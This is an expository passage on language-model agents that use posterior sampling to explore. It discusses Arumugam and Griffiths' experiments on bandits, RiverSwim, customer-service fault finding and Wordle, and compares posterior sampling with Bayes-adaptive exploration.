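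Arumugam and Griffiths tried this with GPT-4o on a bandit with five arms, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Over 100 rounds, choosing at random would give an expected regret of 16. The agent's results depended heavily on its *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. At 1.2, the agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, though they ran it only 20 times. Even at 1, it often behaved greedily and proposed hypotheses that favoured whichever arm had paid most so far. They expected its regret to grow in proportion to time in a longer run.

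In true Thompson sampling, the posterior alone determines how much the agent explores. Here, given the same description of the evidence, the model explored more or less depending on a setting unrelated to the evidence. The good result at 1.2 therefore shows that the designers found a useful setting, not that the model weighs uncertainty correctly.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) argues that semantic priors, the associations a model has with words, also bias how language models explore. On the evidence-relative view, this bias is a fault only if the words carry no information. It would be a fault with arbitrary labels, for example, but may not be with drug names, which can indicate how a drug works.

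Arumugam and Griffiths also used a small version of RiverSwim, in which an agent can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim against the current for a reward of 1. Each stroke upstream succeeds 35% of the time. With GPT-4o the posterior-sampling agent failed, but with o1-mini it did about as well as the standard algorithm. A simpler agent, which showed the model its earlier attempts, found the best policy in just over a quarter of its runs and settled for the small reward in 60%. The posterior-sampling agent again had trouble planning on a longer river. All these models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models explore.

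In a customer-service task, the agent's prior was a list of possible faults that GPT-4o had written. The list sometimes left out the real fault, and posterior sampling cannot recover from that. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the real fault, without telling the agent which one it was, the agent did far better than the other designs.

It also did best in a version of Wordle, where the agent has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns whether each letter it guessed is in the right place, elsewhere in the word or absent. With GPT-4o, it did about as well as the best rival design with the newer DeepSeek-R1. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents the design as a template for other agents.

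Even a perfect version of this agent would sometimes explore less well than a Bayes-adaptive one. Suppose only LIGHT, MIGHT, NIGHT, FIGHT and SIGHT remain possible, and the agent has two attempts left. Posterior sampling draws one word, say LIGHT, and enters all of it even if it learns that the L is wrong. If that attempt fails, it does the same with another word, so its chance of success is 40%. A Bayes-adaptive agent also enters L first. If the L is wrong, this attempt can no longer succeed, so the agent fills the other four places with M, N, F and S to find out which of them is in the word. It then always succeeds on the last attempt.
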